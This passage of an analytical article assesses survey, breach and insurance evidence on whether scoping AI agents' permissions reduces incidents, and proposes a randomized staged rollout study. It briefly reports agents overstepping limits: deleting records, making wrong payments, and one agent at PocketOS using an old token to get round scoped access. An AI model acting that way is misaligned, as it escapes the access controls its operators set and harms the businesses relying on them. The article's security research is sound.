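This is very close to the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person would get, so Teleport probably used that answer to form the groups. The confidence figures also support the assumptions, because Teleport says 67% of organisations were confident, and 0.67 × 72% + 0.33 × 33% also comes to 59%.

| Reconstructed numbers | Over-privileged | Least privilege | Total |
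|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or suspected incident | 111 | 10 | 121 |
| No known incident | 35 | 49 | 84 |
| All organisations | 146 | 59 | 205 |

The 17% therefore rests on about 10 organisations. The usual margin of error for the gap between the two groups is:

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 146 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.12

The gap is 59 points, with a plausible range of about 47 to 71. The ratio is less certain, with a plausible range of about 2.5 to 8, because a few more or fewer incidents in the small group would change it a lot.

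Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. But this margin covers only random sampling error. It is valid only if Teleport's respondents were a random selection of such organisations, and people who agree to a long telephone interview about AI security may not be typical.

### Other explanations for the gap

Scoped permissions could reduce incidents by less than this large association suggests. About 40% of the incidents in the survey are only suspected (24 of the 59 percentage points), and a security leader who knows that the company's AI has too much access may be quicker to suspect the AI when something breaks.

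The reconstructed counts limit how much of the difference mistaken suspicions can explain. About 72 organisations had a confirmed incident. Only 10 organisations in the least-privilege group reported any incident at all, so at least 62 of the 146 over-privileged organisations (42%) must have had a confirmed one. Even if every suspicion in the over-privileged group was wrong, its rate of confirmed incidents was still at least 2.5 times that of the least-privilege group.

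Hindsight is harder to rule out. Suppose an AI system deletes some records, and the interviewer then asks whether it has more access than a person would get. The respondent may say yes because the incident revealed a permission the system shouldn't have had, but might have said no before it. The incident would then have changed the answer, so the answer wouldn't be good evidence that the access caused the incident.

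If 20 of the 111 organisations had changed their answer in this way, moving them back would make the rates 72% and 38% and shrink the gap from 59 points to 34. The gap would disappear only if about 60 of them, more than half, had changed their answer. Hindsight could easily explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Organisations that limit their AI's access are also likely to be careful in other ways. They may test changes more thoroughly, keep better backups and train their staff. Teleport writes that access predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence did, but it publishes no analysis of these factors together.

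Neither industry nor confidence alone can fully explain the least-privilege group's 17% incident rate. If incidents depended only on industry, any group's rate would be an average of the industries' rates, so it couldn't be below the lowest of them, 36%. If they depended only on confidence, it couldn't be below 33%. Several differences combined could still produce a gap of this size.

 

An organisation that runs more AI systems also has more chances for one of them to go wrong, whatever their permissions. Suppose every agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year, regardless of its access (all the numbers in this example are invented). One organisation has 14 agents with broad access, and another has 2 agents with narrow access. Their chances of at least one incident are:

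1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 77% and 1 − 0.9² = 19%

These figures are almost the same as Teleport's 76% and 17%, even though permissions made no difference. A sevenfold difference in the number of agents is large, but the surveyed organisations ranged from 500 employees to more than 10,000. Teleport doesn't report how many AI systems each had.

The result on confidence suggests that something like this is happening. Confident organisations had more than twice the incident rate of the others, but becoming less confident would presumably not prevent incidents. Organisations that use a lot of AI are probably both more confident and more exposed. Similarly, in a survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software, the organisations that felt most prepared were the hardest hit, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*.

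Teleport explains the high rate in financial services by saying that these firms are probably further along in adopting AI. The same explanation could apply to access, since a company that has connected AI to many systems has probably also granted it many permissions. Teleport nonetheless writes in its advertisement for the survey, *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), that one variable "explains everything".

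### Why the result still counts for something

Defenders of the survey can reply that we should expect access to make a difference. An account that can't delete the ledger can't delete it by mistake, and laboratory tests on simulated tasks have found that scoped permissions block most attacks. A large gap is stronger evidence when there is a mechanism that predicts its direction.

However, the mechanism explains a large fall in the severity of incidents more easily than a large fall in the share of companies that have any. Narrow permissions greatly reduced the expected harm from the fictional company's invoice agent but hardly changed the number of wrong actions, so by Teleport's measure the company would have had an incident either way. The survey could still fit the mechanism if respondents mentioned only serious incidents, but Teleport doesn't publish a definition of "incident".

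Teleport could test its claim further with the answers it already has. It combines organisations whose AI has slightly more access than a person with those whose AI has significantly more. If access causes incidents, the second group should have a higher incident rate, so Teleport could report the two groups separately. It could also publish the rates for confirmed incidents alone, and compare organisations of similar size within the same industry.

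The survey is reasonable evidence that excessive access and incidents are correlated. But its figure of 4.5 is a poor estimate of how much a company would reduce incidents by narrowing its agents' access, and is probably too high.

### Sophos and Lumos

Sophos, another security company, commissioned a much larger survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries in early 2026. *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) reports that 71% of their organisations had at least one identity-related breach in the previous year, such as an attacker using a stolen password or key. Most said they stopped their worst attack before it did damage, but 510 organisations did not.

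Of those 510, 207 (41%) blamed weak management of non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses. Examples of weak management include leaving keys in code and forgetting about service accounts. Sophos' summary gives the figure as 41% of identity breaches, but it covers only the worst attack at each organisation that failed to stop it. The 207 are about 4% of everyone in the survey.

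Of all the organisations Sophos surveyed, 34% said they audit these accounts or replace their credentials at least weekly, compared with 24% of those that blamed weak management for their breach. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it may understate the benefit of auditing, because companies are likely to audit more often after a breach.

Attackers also diverted payments more often at organisations that blamed non-human accounts, which matters for an agent that handles payments. This happened at 36% of those organisations, compared with 28% of all 510. Excluding them from the total leaves 303 organisations, where the share works out at about 23%.

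The Sophos findings are decent evidence for managing software accounts carefully, but they group AI agents with backup programs and sensors and don't measure how much access any of them has. Replacing an account's credentials every week doesn't limit its permissions, which could still include deleting the ledger.

The survey by Lumos, which sells software for managing access, is even less useful. *AI, Automation, and Risk in 2026* (2026) reports that only 3.8% of its 133 respondents went a year without an identity-related incident. That is five organisations, far too few to find out what they did differently. Lumos also counts near misses as incidents, which helps explain why almost every organisation had one.

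In the same survey, 55% named the build-up of excessive privileges as one of their biggest challenges. InfoQ reports this as 55% "pointing to excessive privilege as a contributing factor" in incidents, but Lumos asked about challenges, not causes. Some of those respondents may never have had an incident caused by excess access.

Neither survey compares agents that have broad permissions with agents that have narrow ones, so neither can confirm or contradict Teleport.

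### Breach reports and insurance claims

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that, in IBM's annual study of data breaches, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence for the controls than it seems, because only 40% of all the organisations in the study used them. Even if the controls were useless, about 60% of the organisations with an AI-related breach would have lacked them.

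The useful comparison is therefore between 92% and 60%, which still favours access controls. It may somewhat overstate their benefit, because some organisations may have had controls that weren't "proper", which would put the share without proper controls above 60%. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) explains that all 602 organisations in the study had been breached, so there is no unbreached group for comparison. The controls also apply to AI models and data, so they may limit who can access the AI more than what an agent can do.

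Other breach data mostly describe how attackers get in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) lists software flaws as the most common entry point, at 31%, ahead of stolen credentials. Scoped permissions mainly help after a break-in, by limiting what an attacker can do with a compromised account.

Insurance claims have an advantage over surveys because an insurer records a loss when it happens and has a financial reason to establish the cause. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers claims from January 2024 to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, the insurer found no losses from prompt injection or the misuse of AI agents. Losses that occurred because someone believed a fraudulent message, call or request made up 85.3% of the total.

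This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 59% of companies have had a serious AI incident. Both results can be right if most AI incidents cost little. A company that loses a weekend of work to an agent's mistake may never file a claim, and only 3.4% of the claims Resilience received in that half-year led to a loss. An insurer might also record the theft of an agent's token under a more familiar heading, such as a stolen credential.

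Finding no cases is weak evidence when cases would be rare anyway. If Resilience insured 1,000 companies (an invented number), a half-year with no agent-related losses would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 losses per 1,000 companies. Resilience expects such losses to come later.

Its category for governance failures, which includes flaws in privileged access, made up 5.4% of losses. In the previous four half-years, the share was 0%, 15.5%, 1.7% and 6.9%. The share probably depends on a few large claims, so it is weak evidence of whether companies are getting better at controlling access.

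The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has come closer to testing individual controls. In 2023, it matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims data, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* calculates:

signal strength = (chance of a claim or notice without the control) ÷ (chance with it)

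Companies that didn't use special software to manage administrator rights on staff computers were 2.92 times as likely to make an insurance claim, or notify the insurer of a possible one, as companies that did. This was the second-highest ratio for any control. The data covers people's accounts from before companies used AI agents, but it links administrator rights to recorded events rather than events people recalled.

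In the same study, requiring a second proof of identity for administrator accounts scored 0.85, meaning that companies that did this had more claims. The extra login check probably didn't cause attacks. More likely, companies that attackers target more often are also more likely to adopt it. Marsh McLennan examined each control separately, so the 2.92 could similarly overstate the benefit of managing administrator rights.

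Marsh McLennan's updated research, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), doesn't rank managing privileged access among the top five controls. It may still help, but its earlier second place doesn't seem to have lasted.

None of these sources follows the same agents before and after a company narrowed their permissions, and none includes a controlled rollout. Illumio's survey of 1,100 decision-makers doesn't provide this evidence either.

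### A study that could answer the question

Companies that plan to narrow their agents' permissions could learn much more by doing it in stages and drawing lots for the order. Suppose ten companies contribute 20 agents each, and each agent handles 10,000 tasks a year. Agents in the same team often share credentials and supervisors, so each team moves together. The organisers sort the teams into five groups of equal size and run the study for a year:

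1. For two months, all the agents keep their existing access. The companies log what scoped permissions would have refused, without refusing it.
2. Every two months, one more group moves to scoped permissions, in the order of the draw.
3. By the last two months, all five groups have moved.

In most months, some agents have scoped permissions and others don't. A better model or a rise in forged invoices affects both sets of agents at once, so nobody can mistake it for an effect of the permissions. Drawing lots for the order also prevents the most careful teams from all going first. Over the year, agents complete about a million tasks under each arrangement.

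The companies would have to agree beforehand on what to count:

| Measure, per 1,000 agent tasks | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Wrong payments, changes, deletions and disclosures that took effect |
| Severity | Money lost and hours spent on recovery |
| Blocked tasks | Legitimate work that failed or had to wait for a permission |
| Attempts outside the task | Actions that scoped permissions refused, or would have refused |
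| Workarounds | Tasks that an agent or employee completed through another account |

Severity needs its own measure because a count of incidents could miss most of the benefit, as it would for the invoice agent.

Counting attempts separately would also help to distinguish the effect of limiting access from changes in agents' behaviour. If agents attempt the same number of wrong actions under both arrangements but fewer take effect, the permissions caused the reduction. If attempts fall too, the teams may also have improved their instructions. Workarounds matter because a scoped account does little good if the agent finds an old token, as one did at PocketOS.

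The study has to be large because serious incidents are rare. For two groups with incident rates r₁ and r₂ per task, the number of tasks needed in each is roughly:

tasks per group ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

If scoping halves serious incidents from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000, a study needs about 470,000 tasks with scoped permissions and as many with broader access to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a year would take 47 years to process 470,000. Agents in the same company also tend to fail in similar ways, which increases the number of tasks needed. A million tasks under each arrangement would allow for some of this.

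The people who judge incidents shouldn't know which permissions the agent had, or they might blame broad access out of habit. The organisers could also send all the agents harmless forged invoices to test protection against prompt injection much sooner than if they waited for real attacks.

The study would knowingly leave some agents with too much access, but a large company can't change every agent on the same day anyway, and choosing the order at random needn't delay anyone. Companies should still take agents out of super-user accounts before the study begins. The study would then compare the broad access of an ordinary job with access limited to the task, and researchers could test administrator accounts in disposable copies of the systems.

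Insurers could get a rougher answer with less effort. Before each policy year, they could ask companies how many agents they run and how many of those can delete records, send money or change permissions. Among companies with similar numbers of agents, insurers could then check whether those with more agents holding these permissions made more claims. Because companies would answer before the year's incidents, hindsight couldn't affect what they said about access.
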